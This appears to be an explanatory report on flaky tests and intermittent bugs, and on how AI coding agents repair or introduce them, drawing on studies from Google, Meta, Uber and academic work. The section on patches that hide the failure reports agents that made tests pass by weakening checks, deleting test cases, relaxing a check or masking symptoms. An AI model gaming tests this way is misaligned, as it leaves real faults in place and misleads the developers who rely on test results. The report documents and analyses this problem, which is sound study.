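Network trouble accounts for only 6 percent of the Apache fixes, but it is far more prominent when researchers run tests repeatedly and record the failures. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 810 flaky tests that *FlakeFlagger* (Alshammari, Morris and colleagues, 2021) had found by running the test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each. For each pair of tests, the researchers divided the number of runs in which both failed by the number in which at least one failed. Grouping the tests by this ratio put 75 percent of them in clusters that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. Four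 of the researchers then read the error messages and traced most clusters to unreliable networks and outside services.

The two studies are compatible. Network outages seldom appear in a count of fixes because developers can't repair them by changing code. A count of flaky tests also exaggerates the number of separate faults, since, judging by the figures, about 600 of the 810 tests fall into roughly 45 clusters.

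### How much flakiness companies see

Luo and colleagues obtained their Google figures directly from the company. Alshammari and colleagues cite a similar rate for two Microsoft products. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) includes the second Google figure and the SAP figure. SAP HANA is a database that many companies use to run their business software, and its source code is private.

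| Company | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google | share of test failures that come from flaky tests | 4.56% (73,000 of 1.6 million a day) |
| Google | share of CI runs that fail because of flaky tests | 3.5% |
| Microsoft (Windows and Dynamics) | share of test failures that come from flaky tests | about 5% |
| SAP (HANA) | share of existing unit tests that are flaky in 30 runs | 0.07% (13 of 19,947) |

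Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake. The share of failures caused by flaky tests depends on how much broken code developers submit as well as on how flaky the tests are, and the share of tests found to be flaky depends on how many times someone ran them.

Rerunning failed tests takes a lot of computing time even when the rate of flaky failures is low. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that SAP uses 500 hours of computing a day to rerun failed HANA tests, counting only the checks before code enters the main branch.

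### Flaky tests that caught real faults in Chromium

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, publishes its test results, so outsiders can study an industrial-scale CI system. When a Chromium test fails, the system reruns it up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and lets the build through; otherwise the build fails.

For *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023), Haben, Habchi and colleagues collected 10,000 consecutive builds from one Linux test system over nine months of 2022. They treated a failure as a sign of a real fault if it persisted through every rerun, and as a false alarm otherwise. By that definition, they found 1,833,831 false alarms and 17,171 real failures.

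The researchers then trained a model on the first 8,000 builds to recognise flaky tests by the words in their code, and applied it to the failures in the last 2,000. When the model classed a failure as flaky, it was right 99.2 percent of the time. But it also classed 1,768 of the 2,320 real failures as flaky, so a team that trusted it would have dismissed 76.2 percent of them. The model could be right so often and still miss most real failures because flaky failures outnumbered real ones by 94 to one, so classing every failure as flaky would have been right 98.9 percent of the time.

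Much of this was plain error by the model, but 463 of the misjudged failures came from tests that had been flaky before, and a perfect detector of flaky tests would have dismissed those too. Across the data set, 897 (38 percent) of the 2,343 tests that revealed a persistent fault were flaky in other builds. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with a persistent fault, every test that revealed it had a history of flakiness.

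A test's history of flakiness is therefore a poor reason to ignore its next failure. We can't tell from the study how many of the 1.8 million vanishing failures came from real faults, because its definition counts them all as false alarms, including any caused by an intermittent bug in the browser.

One of the study's examples may be such a case. A test that prints a very large image timed out after 31 seconds, then passed in 15 when rerun, so the system labelled it flaky. According to the developers' bug report, the test requests a huge amount of memory in the browser's graphics process, which sometimes runs out of memory and crashes. Few users will print an image that large, but the crash is in the browser, not the test.

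### How reruns and quarantine lists hide bugs

Suppose a product bug makes a test fail with probability p on each run. Under Chromium's rule, the build fails only if the first run and all five reruns fail, which has probability p⁶ if the runs are independent.

| p | First run fails | Build fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.0001% |

If a build stops only when a test fails six times in a row, a bug that makes the test fail in a random half of runs would stop only one build in 64. Luo and colleagues report that Google reran failing tests ten times, which would reduce the rate to one build in 2,048. Reruns separate repeatable failures from intermittent ones, but this rule treats the intermittent ones as harmless. The first failure stays in the log, but nobody is required to read it.

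A quarantine list hides even more. The CI system skips the listed tests, or runs them and ignores the results, until someone repairs them. Suppose the bank quarantines its transfer test because a slow server keeps causing timeouts. If a later change breaks transfers completely, the CI system will skip the only test that would detect the fault, or ignore its result. In Chromium, quarantining every test with a flaky record would have let through the 1,766 builds mentioned above, or 73 percent of the builds with a persistent fault.

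Developers have good reasons for both practices. Chromium averaged about 183 vanishing failures per build, far too many to investigate. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023), written partly at BMW, and *Discerning Legitimate Failures From False Alerts* (2021) warn that developers who see too many false alarms lose trust in their tests and start to ignore real failures. Haben and colleagues also cite a service at Apple that scores tests by how often their results change. Apple used it to cut flakiness by 44 percent and lost less than 1 percent of its fault detection. But if Apple counted only persistent failures as faults, that loss excludes intermittent bugs.

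A company can use a rerun to decide whether to merge a change and still learn from the first failure. In Chromium, 87.9 percent of flaky tests had already flaked at least once in the previous 35 builds, so a flaky failure in a test with no flakes in that window is more unusual and deserves a closer look. So does a test that turns flaky after a long stable period, since Luo and colleagues found that 78 percent of flaky tests were flaky when developers first wrote them. A recent change to the product is a plausible cause of the new flakiness.

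### Is a failure that vanishes on rerun harmless?

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, gives an answer that depends on a few assumptions. Take 1,000 test failures at the bank and assume that:

- 200 come from repeatable bugs in the product, which fail on every rerun
- of the other 800, 23 percent (184) come from intermittent bugs in the product, as in the Apache data
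- the remaining 616 are harmless, meaning that the cause is in the test or its environment
- each intermittent cause, harmless or not, makes the test fail in 10 percent of runs, independently.

The bank now reruns each test once.

| Cause | Failures | Chance that the rerun passes | Failures that vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable product bug | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Intermittent product bug | 184 | 90% | about 166 |
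| Test or environment | 616 | 90% | about 554 |

P(harmless, given that it vanished) = 554 / (554 + 166) ≈ 77%

Before the rerun, the chance that a failure was harmless was 62 percent. A passing rerun raises that chance only by ruling out repeatable bugs. Nearly one in four failures that disappear on a rerun still come from a product bug, and further passes do not change this proportion, because a pass is equally likely under both remaining causes.

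More passing reruns can even be evidence of a product bug. If harmless causes produce failures in 30 percent of runs and product bugs in only 1 percent, the chance that the original failure was harmless is 70 percent after one passing rerun but 37 percent after five. It falls because a rare product bug is much more likely than a frequent timeout to cause no failures in five runs. If the two rates were swapped, five passes would raise the chance to 95 percent.

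The answer depends most on the 23 percent figure, which comes from repaired tests in open-source projects and may not apply to the bank's failures. If the product share were 5 percent and failure rates were equal, 95 percent of vanishing failures would be harmless. The bank could estimate its own share by investigating a random sample of its vanishing failures. In a project as large as Chromium, even a 1 percent share would mean nearly two vanishing failures from product bugs in each build.

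Some environmental failures may not be harmless either. If a brief network delay makes the transfer test fail, the same delay could make a customer's transfer fail, and the bank may want its software to handle such delays.

### More runs find more flaky tests

In the FlakeFlagger experiment, Alshammari and colleagues used more than five years of computing time and restarted the machine after every run. They found 811 flaky tests among 22,245, or 3.6 percent. (Parry and colleagues left out one that had no error messages.) From the failure rates, they estimated how many of these tests a smaller number of runs would have found, treating the runs as independent:

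| Runs of each test suite | Share of the 811 flaky tests found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

The last row is 100 percent by definition, because the experiment stopped there. More than a third of the tests failed in ten or fewer of the 10,000 runs, so other tests with even lower failure rates probably never failed during the experiment.

The number of runs needed to find flaky tests also differed widely between projects, so a team can't choose a sensible number by copying another project. For Alluxio, a data-storage system, ten runs would have found none of the 116 flaky tests and 100 runs would have found 91 percent. For WildFly, a server for Java applications, 1,000 runs would have found only 4 percent of the 23 flaky tests.

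The SAP figure of 0.07 percent comes from only 30 runs. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 3 percent chance of failing at least once in 30, so the figure does not show that HANA's tests are more stable than those of the 24 Java projects.

Finding flaky tests depends on the conditions of the runs as well as their number. Other researchers, using different machines, had already found flaky tests in the same versions of some of these projects. In 10,000 runs, Alshammari and colleagues reproduced only 10 of the 20 flaky tests from one earlier data set and 28 of the 70 from another.

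*A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* describes an experiment that ran the test suite of Qiskit, a quantum computing toolkit, 10,000 times for each of 23 releases. It found 62 flaky tests among 27,026, with a median failure probability of 0.0009, or nine failures in 10,000 runs. Qiskit's developers pointed out that the first version of the experiment ran more tests in parallel than their own CI system does. When the researchers repeated it with less parallelism, they saw less flakiness. Load was triggering some failures, so a company whose tests pass on quiet machines may still see failures on busy ones.

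### Detectors that read the test code

Finding flaky tests by rerunning them is slow. Parry (2023) estimates that finding 158 of them with up to 2,500 reruns would take 1.6 years on a single processor core. Researchers have therefore built detectors that predict from a test's source code whether it is flaky. Some of these detectors have reported F1 scores above 0.9. F1 combines the share of flagged tests that are flaky with the share of flaky tests that are flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1.

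In July 2026, Gültekin and colleagues showed that the high scores of several flaky-test detectors depended on flaws in the evaluations. They began with Flakify, which uses a language model trained on code, and IDoFT, a benchmark of 3,813 tests. The scores below are averages over flaky and non-flaky tests, weighted by the number of tests of each kind.

| Evaluation of Flakify on IDoFT | Weighted F1 |
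|---|---|
| With the original software | 0.95 |
| After removing leaked training data | 0.88 |
| On projects absent from training | 0.80 |
| Labelling every test flaky, on those same projects | 0.80 |

The leak arose because the software reused one model from round to round, so the model had already trained on tests that should have been new to it.

IDoFT also lets a detector succeed by recognising repairs, because its "non-flaky" examples are repaired flaky tests. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (Berndt, Kessel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all the repaired tests in one project contained the same added line, `Enums.iterations=0;`. Checking for that line alone gave an F1 score of 96 percent.

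To remove the shortcut, Gültekin and colleagues built a new data set from 57 projects. They kept 1,319 flaky tests that developers had confirmed, and counted a test as non-flaky only if it gave the same result in all 500 runs. They trained two detectors similar to the published ones. On projects not used in training, the detectors' F1 scores for flaky tests were 0.035 and 0.070, while labelling every test flaky scored 0.054. When tests from the same projects appeared in both training and evaluation, the scores on the same data rose to 0.746 and 0.686. The detectors had learned patterns specific to particular projects, which did not help them classify tests from other projects.

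That is a problem for a company with private code, which is unfamiliar by definition. Training on the company's own tests may not solve it. Berndt, Kessel and colleagues describe an earlier detector at SAP that scored 0.95 on an internal benchmark but did so poorly on data from the production system that SAP never deployed it.

Reading the code can reveal some kinds of flakiness. On FlakeBench, a collection weighted toward causes visible in the test code, Gültekin and colleagues' detectors found 261 of 263 flaky tests. Many other causes appear only when the test runs. The same team searched more than 450,000 public CI runs for end-to-end tests, which operate a whole application the way a user would, and found 86 that had both passed and failed on the same version. Even with the code and the CI log, they could identify a cause for only 36 (42 percent). One test of a currency exchange failed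 44 times and passed three times because it was waiting for live price data, and no one could tell from its code how slow the price service was that day.

A stronger model would not remove this limit, because the information is missing from its input. To judge an intermittent failure at a company, a coding agent needs records of the failing run and often a way to rerun the test under different conditions.

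### Flakiness in tests written by AI

Tests written by coding agents and other language-model tools can also be flaky. In the study that supplied the SAP figure, Berndt, Bach and colleagues gave two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, the existing test files of four databases and asked for more tests. They ran the old and new tests 30 times each. Of the models' tests, the table counts only those that worked.

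| Database | Flaky existing tests | Flaky tests by GPT-4o | Flaky tests by Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA (private) | 13 of 19,947 (0.07%) | 5 of 1,678 (0.30%) | 6 of 1,773 (0.34%) |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 (0.61%) | 1 of 550 (0.18%) | 4 of 560 (0.71%) |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 4 of 126,774 (0.003%) | 6 of 52,276 (0.01%) |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 42 of 57,591 (0.07%) | 47 of 100,794 (0.05%) |

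The models' tests were flaky more often in seven of the eight comparisons, but the numbers are small. The HANA result is especially fragile because nine of the 11 flaky tests are in one file, where both models reused an existing function that raises a counter and never resets it. That function was already making older tests flaky.

Most of the models' flaky tests provide no evidence about timing bugs in the databases. In 72 of the 115, all for DuckDB, the model assumed a query would return rows in a fixed order, though the query didn't specify one. DuckDB may return such rows in any order, so the error is in the test. Nine of the 115 involved threads.

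A second experiment tested whether models copy flakiness from the examples they see. The researchers gave existing tests a check that failed at random half the time, then asked the models for more tests. GPT-4o copied the check into 69 percent of its new HANA tests and 42 percent of its new MySQL tests. Mistral copied it into 78 and 58 percent. Berndt, Bach and colleagues suggest that the models relied more on the supplied file for HANA because they had not seen its source code in training. This is a rare comparison of intermittent behaviour in private and public code, but it includes only one private database, so other differences between HANA and MySQL could explain the gap. Whatever the explanation, it makes sense to repair flaky tests before giving them to a model as examples.

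The largest comparison of flakiness in tests written by people and by the coding agents companies now use is much less informative than its size suggests. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) collected 179,732 files from agents' code contributions and 24,941 from people's. A program searched the Python test code for patterns that often accompany flakiness, such as fixed pauses, random numbers and file access. The "candidate rate" was 0.435 for agents and 0.301 for people. The abstract gives 0.41 and 0.30, with the agents' figure based on a random sample the same size as the human set.

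These rates seem to be the number of suspicious patterns matched per file, which is one of the paper's two definitions. They are not percentages of flaky tests. The paper also defines them as the percentage of files with a suspicious pattern, but that fits less well, because the four kinds of pattern occur in 5.2, 4.6, 1.3 and 0.2 percent of the agents' files, or 11.3 percent at most. If the rates count matches per file, agents could score higher simply because their files contain more test code. The program found recognisable checks of a result in 16 percent of the agents' files and 7 percent of the human ones. A match is also weak evidence of flakiness, since a test that reads the same unchanging file on every run is repeatable.

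Jhanglani and colleagues planned to run 1,000 flagged tests from each group 100 times to check whether they were flaky. They define a confirmed flakiness rate for this step but report no value for it, and they state in their introduction that they did not execute the tests. Their data therefore support the claim that agents' test files use random numbers and file access somewhat more often than people's, but do not show whether agents write more flaky tests.

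## How AI agents repair and introduce intermittent bugs

Coding agents have repaired many intermittent bugs in company code, but mostly bugs that another tool had already found and could trigger again. When agents have only a vague report or a few log lines from production, they often start by assuming the wrong cause. Little is known about how often agents' own patches introduce intermittent bugs. The larger repair trials all used models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates probably understate what current models can do.

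### Trials that removed flaky bugs first

Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, tested an agent called Passerine on 178 bugs from Google's private issue tracker. Passerine ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and made 20 independent attempts at each bug. A patch counted as "plausible" if it passed the tests that had exposed the bug, and "valid" if a manual review found that it did the same thing as the developers' own fix. Each percentage below is the share of bugs for which at least one of the 20 attempts succeeded.

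| Who or what reported the bug | Bugs | Plausible patch | Valid patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Test-order analyser | 50 | 68% | 24% |
| Both machine sources together | 100 | 73% | 43% |

Sanitizers check a running program for errors such as reading past the end of an array. They can also detect data races, in which two threads use the same memory with nothing controlling the order and at least one writes to it. Some of the 50 sanitizer bugs may depend on timing, but the results don't separate them.

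Google's test-order analyser finds tests whose results depend on which tests ran before them. Such a test looks flaky when the order varies, but the analyser supplied an order in which the test fails every time. Rondon and colleagues also removed any bugs that were still flaky, so Passerine worked only on failures it could repeat.

Machine reports usually include commands to reproduce the failure, which probably explains much of the difference in success. In attempts that produced no plausible patch, Passerine edited the right file 53.8 percent of the time for machine-reported bugs and 3.5 percent of the time for human-reported ones.

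Google's bugs also differ from SWE-bench's in ways unrelated to contamination. In a separate sample of 2,000 Google bugs, only 18 percent of the descriptions contained two or more likely names from the code, compared with about 60 percent in SWE-bench, so an agent has fewer words to search the code for. Google's fixes were also larger, with only about 40 percent changing fewer than 100 lines, compared with nearly all SWE-bench fixes.

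*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Meta, built on the company's Llama models, that repairs code after a test fails. Meta also filtered out intermittent failures where it could, first using a rule-based program to try to identify tests that fail inconsistently. Some flaky failures still got through, and after engineers complained, the team gave the agent a more isolated environment. The agent solved 42.3 percent of an internal benchmark of 123 failures, and engineers merged 25.5 percent of its patches during three months of real use. These success rates mainly describe repeatable failures in private code.

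### Repairing flaky tests at Uber

Uber built a system specifically for flaky tests. Its code in the Go programming language fills a single repository of more than 100 million lines, far more than a model can read at once. *FlakyGuard* describes how the system finds the few functions that matter:

1. It simplifies the test. Uber's tests often contain ten or more similar cases, and models tended to work on the wrong one, so the system keeps only the flaky case.
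2. It runs the simplified test 1,000 times. If the test never fails, the system runs the whole group of tests another 1,000 times, in case one test interferes with another. If there is still no failure, it gives up.
3. It records which functions call which during a failing run. This map leaves out code that the test never reaches.
4. Starting from the test, a language model picks the calls that look relevant and follows only those. In one example, this reduced 264 functions to 27, and a final selection reduced them to 5.
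5. The model writes down a probable cause and a plan, then a patch. It can try up to 18 patches, from three sets of functions, two plans for each set and three patches for each plan.
6. The system compiles the code and reruns the test as many times as it did when looking for the failure. Every run must pass before a developer sees the patch.

Over six months, Uber tried to repair 1,115 flaky tests with a system that used OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The system reproduced 798 of the failures and produced a passing patch for 380. Developers accepted 197 patches, which is 52 percent of those proposed and 18 percent of the original tests. Of these, 72 dealt with thread timing or other scheduling, and 65 dealt with collections that Go reads in random order.

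One test expected a background task to call the function `UpdateInfo`, but sometimes finished before the task called it. The call was several layers down in the product code. When the model had only the test, it relaxed the check to make the call optional, but when it also had the product code, it made the test wait for the background task.

FlakyGuard repaired 194 of 295 reproducible flaky tests, while a method that showed the model only the test code repaired 134. Two context-gathering methods taken from agents built for ordinary bugs repaired 158 and 159. Finding the right code evidently made a large difference, even with the same model.

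FlakyGuard is allowed to edit only the test, so it can't repair a fault in the product. If such a fault causes the test to fail, a patch that makes the test pass may remove the only warning of it. About 23 percent of flaky tests in the Apache projects had exposed a product fault, but Uber does not report how many of its own did.

### Repairing data races and deadlocks

For faults in the product itself, Uber starts with a race detector, which reports two uses of the same memory when nothing in the program forces their order. It can do so even if the result is correct on that run. In the bank example, the detector could detect the missing lock even if the two deposits did not collide within a microsecond, so a test run can catch faults that almost never produce a wrong balance.

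Uber's detector finds 5 to 15 new data races a day, and developers took an average of 11 days to close a report. *DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives a language model the racing code and a similar race that an Uber expert had already fixed. To find a similar race, the system strips each piece of code down to its thread operations and shared variables. Without this step, the search would match code by its business purpose, even though two payment functions can race for different reasons.

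Dr.Fix runs every test in the changed packages 1,000 times with the race detector on, then sends the patch to a developer. Over 18 months, using GPT-4 Turbo, it produced patches for 224 of 404 reproducible races (55 percent), and developers accepted 193 of them (86 percent). That acceptance rate is much higher than FlakyGuard's, perhaps because the detector identifies the two conflicting lines from the start.

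Behrang and colleagues then tested other models on races from previous years. They had collected 747 but could no longer reproduce 344 of them, mostly because the code had changed, leaving 403 for the test. GPT-4o fixed 47 percent of these without an example and 66 percent with one. The newer o1-preview fixed 73 percent with examples. The team judged these fixes by tests and spot checks, without developers' reviews.

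Race detectors do not cover every concurrency bug. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent called ConFixAgent on 43 bugs in Java programs, ten of them deadlocks. ConFixAgent uses Java Pathfinder, which runs a program under many different thread orders and looks for crashes, failed checks and deadlocks. The agent selects code that could be involved in the failure, asks GPT-4 Turbo for a patch, and sends any new error report back to the model, for up to five attempts.

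ConFixAgent repaired only 4 of the 10 deadlocks but 29 of the 33 other bugs. Over five full runs, it repaired an average of 76 percent of the bugs, while SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent, averaged 40 percent with GPT-4 and the same bug reports. As at Uber, selecting which code to show the model improved the results. When the researchers gave ConFixAgent's model the whole program instead, its average fell to 62 percent.

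These were easy conditions compared with the bank's. Of the 43 programs, 36 have fewer than 300 lines. All come from public collections, so GPT-4 Turbo may have seen some of them in training. Li and colleagues also left out bugs that Java Pathfinder could not find, so the agent's success rate applies only to bugs that a tool can already expose.

### Patches that hide the failure

Retries and delays are the obvious ways to mask a failure without fixing its cause, but a lock can also mask one. In the simplified code below, `with lock` lets only one thread at a time run the indented lines.

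The bank's original deposit code:

```
balance = read_balance()
write_balance(balance + amount)
```

A masking patch:

```
with lock:
    balance = read_balance()
with lock:
    write_balance(balance + amount)
```

A real repair:

```
with lock:
    balance = read_balance()
    write_balance(balance + amount)
```

The masking patch locks each read and write of the balance separately, so a race detector reports nothing. But thread A releases the lock after reading, and thread B can then read the same old balance before A writes, in which case one deposit is still lost. If this happens twice in a million pairs of deposits, the patch has a 99.8 percent chance of passing 1,000 test runs of one pair each. The real repair holds the lock from the read through the write.

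Behrang and colleagues describe a similar problem in Uber's code. A program starts 99 background tasks and waits for all of them to finish, but each task registers itself only after it has started. The wait can therefore end before some tasks have registered, and the program then reads their shared results too early. A lock around that read would stop the detector from reporting the problem, but the program could still read an incomplete set of results. Dr.Fix removed the cause by changing the code to register each task before starting it.

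The easiest way to mask a test failure is to make the test check less. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, a 2026 case study of agents that repair user interface tests, describes agents that got tests to pass by weakening checks or deleting a test case. Uber's developers rejected patches like the one that made the `UpdateInfo` call optional, but they accepted a patch that lengthened a test's timer from 1 to 200 milliseconds so that a stop signal would arrive before the timer fired. This is probably good enough for a test, although the old failure could still occur if the machine stalls for long enough.

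The trials differed in how well they could detect masking:

| Trial | Checks on a patch | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Passerine | the bug's own tests, then manual comparison with the real fix | little after the manual review, but the tests alone accepted many patches that did not match the fix |
| Meta's agent | tests, code analysis, a second model as judge, an engineer's review | a fault that the tests, the judge and the engineer all miss |
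| FlakyGuard | usually 1,000 clean runs and a developer's review | a rare failure, or a weaker test that the reviewer accepts |
| Dr.Fix | 1,000 clean runs with a race detector and a developer's review | a lost update with a separate lock on each step |
| ConFixAgent | Java Pathfinder, 100 runs with random thread orders, manual review | a failure outside the thread orders and checks that the tool covers |

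Passerine produced passing patches for 34 of the 50 bugs involving order-dependent tests, but manual comparison showed that for 22 of those 34, no patch matched the real fix. Rondon and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one test order and that this check may be too lenient. Some of the 22 bugs may have received an acceptable alternative fix, but a company that looked only at test results would have counted all 34 as repaired.

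Meta trained its judge to reject patches that pass a test inappropriately. In an offline trial, about 87 percent of its rejections were correct. That figure doesn't measure how many bad patches the judge accepted.

Repeated runs help only if the original failure is frequent enough. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 runs without any repair. Uber's developers rejected some Dr.Fix patches as incorrect even though the patches had passed every run. Java Pathfinder handles delays better than repeated runs do, because it chooses the thread order and can try an order that a delay would make rare in normal use.

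### Diagnosis with current models

Most recent evidence on the strongest models comes from diagnosis tasks, in which an agent has to find the cause of a bug but not repair it. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 past bugs from 11 open-source systems that run across several servers. The agent receives the incident report, any accompanying logs, and the code from before the fix, and has to identify the passages of code that caused the failure.

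| Model | Faulty passages found | Named passages that were right | Bugs with unstable diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 46.0% | 14 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.8% | 49.0% | 19 (16%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 37.3% | 23 (19%) |

A diagnosis counts as unstable if the share of faulty passages the model finds varies by more than 20 percentage points across three attempts. More than half of the passages each model named were not part of the cause, so an engineer or repair agent would still have to sort through them.

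Among bug reports with no usable error trace, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8 percent of the faulty passages when the text named a faulty function, but 65.6 percent when it named neither the function nor its file. A customer who complains about a missing deposit will seldom name the function responsible.

Small choices early in the search could decide the outcome. For one bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates servers, agents opened the same log in both successful and failed attempts. In the successful attempts, they searched it for the word "Exception" and found the relevant error. In the others, they read particular lines or searched for messages about electing a lead server, and found unrelated errors.

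A wrong diagnosis can also misdirect a repair. In a trial on six bugs, Jiang and colleagues found that a repair agent edited the faulty passage in 50 percent of attempts when given a good diagnosis, 11 percent when given none and 0 percent when given a poor one. Six bugs are too few to measure the effect precisely. The main benchmark also mixes timing bugs with other failures, so its overall scores don't show how well the models handle timing bugs.

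Other benchmarks test how well agents diagnose failing cloud systems. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) saves the state of a system during each of 754 deliberate faults and replays it, so that every agent sees the same evidence. The best accuracy in naming the cause was 78 percent on one application and 68 percent on another. In about 30 percent of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it. Replaying a saved state makes the comparison fair, but it also means that agents don't have to diagnose a condition that has already passed.

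*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into a running system and includes failures that persist after their trigger is gone. Across its 90 problems, leading agents' results differed by up to 40 percent between kinds of failure, so an average over all 90 could hide a serious weakness on the kind a company cares about.

Grading a written diagnosis by its wording can also be misleading. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model attributed failed uploads to an unspecified "backend service, API, or database", but the real cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers. The answer still scored highly because it shared phrases such as "file upload" with the correct one.

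### Intermittent bugs in a live private system

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026), a small field report, is the only one of these studies to combine private code, intermittent failures and an agent working on a live system. It reports on Anthropic's agent Claude Code during eight database incidents in ten days at a large technology company. The system sends marketing messages by WhatsApp, text message and e-mail.

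Five incidents depended on concurrency, and in all five the agent's first diagnosis or fix was wrong. In one, a job held a lock on a database row that its own next step needed, so it waited for itself until it timed out. The agent's first fix saved the result earlier to release the lock, but the job then failed another 12 times in six minutes. The third change worked because it stopped that part of the job from holding the lock at all.

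The agent had full access to the code and could run tests on a local database. For the production database, it had to write a query and wait for a person to run it, and the lock might be gone by then. Lack of access was a factor in all five cases and the only limit in one. In the other four, the agent also made a reasoning error, such as holding on to an early theory.

The first fix held in two of the three incidents that did not depend on concurrency. In the third, a program kept crashing because it loaded an entire audience of customers into memory at once. The quick fix, a masking patch, raised the memory limit from 2 to 4 gibibytes, which stopped the crashes but left the loading code unchanged.

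The results are consistent with the idea that intermittent bugs are especially hard in private systems, since the missing evidence was inside the company's production environment. But they don't establish it, because there was no comparison with similar bugs in public code. Pinto also worked at the company, directed the agent and classified its errors. The report is weak evidence about the limits of the strongest models, because a DeepSeek model handled about 79 percent of the agent's model calls and Claude Opus only about 17 percent.

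### Intermittent bugs that agents introduce

It is hard to find controlled measurements of how often agents' patches add races, leaks or timing faults to existing software. The closest figures come from *CONCUR*, which had models write small concurrent Java programs from scratch and checked the programs with Java Pathfinder. Its 115 tasks are 43 textbook-based problems and 72 variants of them. The table shows first-attempt results.

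| Model | Programs that passed | Race reports | Deadlock reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 (77%) | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78 (68%) | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 (66%) | 5 | 6 |

Between 7 and 10 percent of each model's programs contained a race or a deadlock, assuming no program had both. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the published error counts for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro do not cover all their failed programs. A manual review of 115 passing programs from all the models also found faults in nine, including two that did not end their threads properly.

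The rates could be higher or lower for patches to a company's code. Each CONCUR task explicitly requires a concurrent program, whereas an agent asked to make deposits faster has to notice that two threads share the balance. But an existing project may contain well-tested locks that the agent can reuse. All three models are also older than the current leading models.

Reports from real projects confirm that intermittent bugs occur in code written with AI, but they give no rate. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a security-testing system whose developers wrote more than 90 percent of the code with help from language models. One service froze after a few hours because of a deadlock. In another part, several processes wrote to the same file, and the system submitted the wrong results. The developers found the code harder to debug because they had not written it. However, people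 write deadlocks too, and the project had no version written without AI for comparison.

An AI agent also wrote the first version of the messaging system in Pinto's report, about 241,000 lines, and many of the defects appeared only with real data and production load. Pinto also doesn't compare the agent's work with human work, and not all of the defects were timing bugs.

One larger study of agents' patches, *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), looked for quality problems in bug fixes after projects had merged them. Bugs were less common than problems such as duplicated text and overly complex code, but they were often severe. Finding these problems by reading code, like finding suspicious patterns in agents' test files, does not show how often the program fails when it runs.

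Directly comparing how often people and agents introduce races would take thousands of patches. Uber's 5 to 15 new races a day come from about 1,500 code changes, or roughly 3 to 10 per 1,000, and some of those races were already in older code. If people's patches introduced a detectable race 0.5 percent of the time and agents' patches 1 percent, a study would need about 4,700 patches from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. Leaks would be harder to count, since they may cause no failure until a program has run for hours or days.

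## How much testing it takes to rule out a rare failure

If an agent passes every trial, a short calculation based on the number of trials gives an upper limit on how often it fails, but no amount of testing can prove that it never fails.

### The rule of three

Let f be the share of tasks that an agent gets wrong, and suppose each task is an independent draw from the same kind of work. The chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for f:

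(1 − f)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

f ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound because, if the true rate were any higher, there would have been less than a 5 percent chance of running n tests with no failures.

When testing finds no failures, the usual margin-of-error formula is no help because it gives a rate of zero, plus or minus zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes the rule of three as a simple replacement that is very accurate for large n. Surgeons can use the rule for complications they have not yet seen, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for groups of more than 30 patients. It somewhat overstates the risk in smaller groups, giving an upper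 bound of 30 percent for ten patients when the exact bound is 26 percent.

Suppose a company merges 50,000 changes by agents each month:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 2,500 |
| 500 (all of SWE-bench Verified) | 0.6% | 300 |
| 2,294 (all of SWE-bench) | 0.13% | 65 |
| 11,133 (all of SWE-Bench++) | 0.027% | 13 |
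| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

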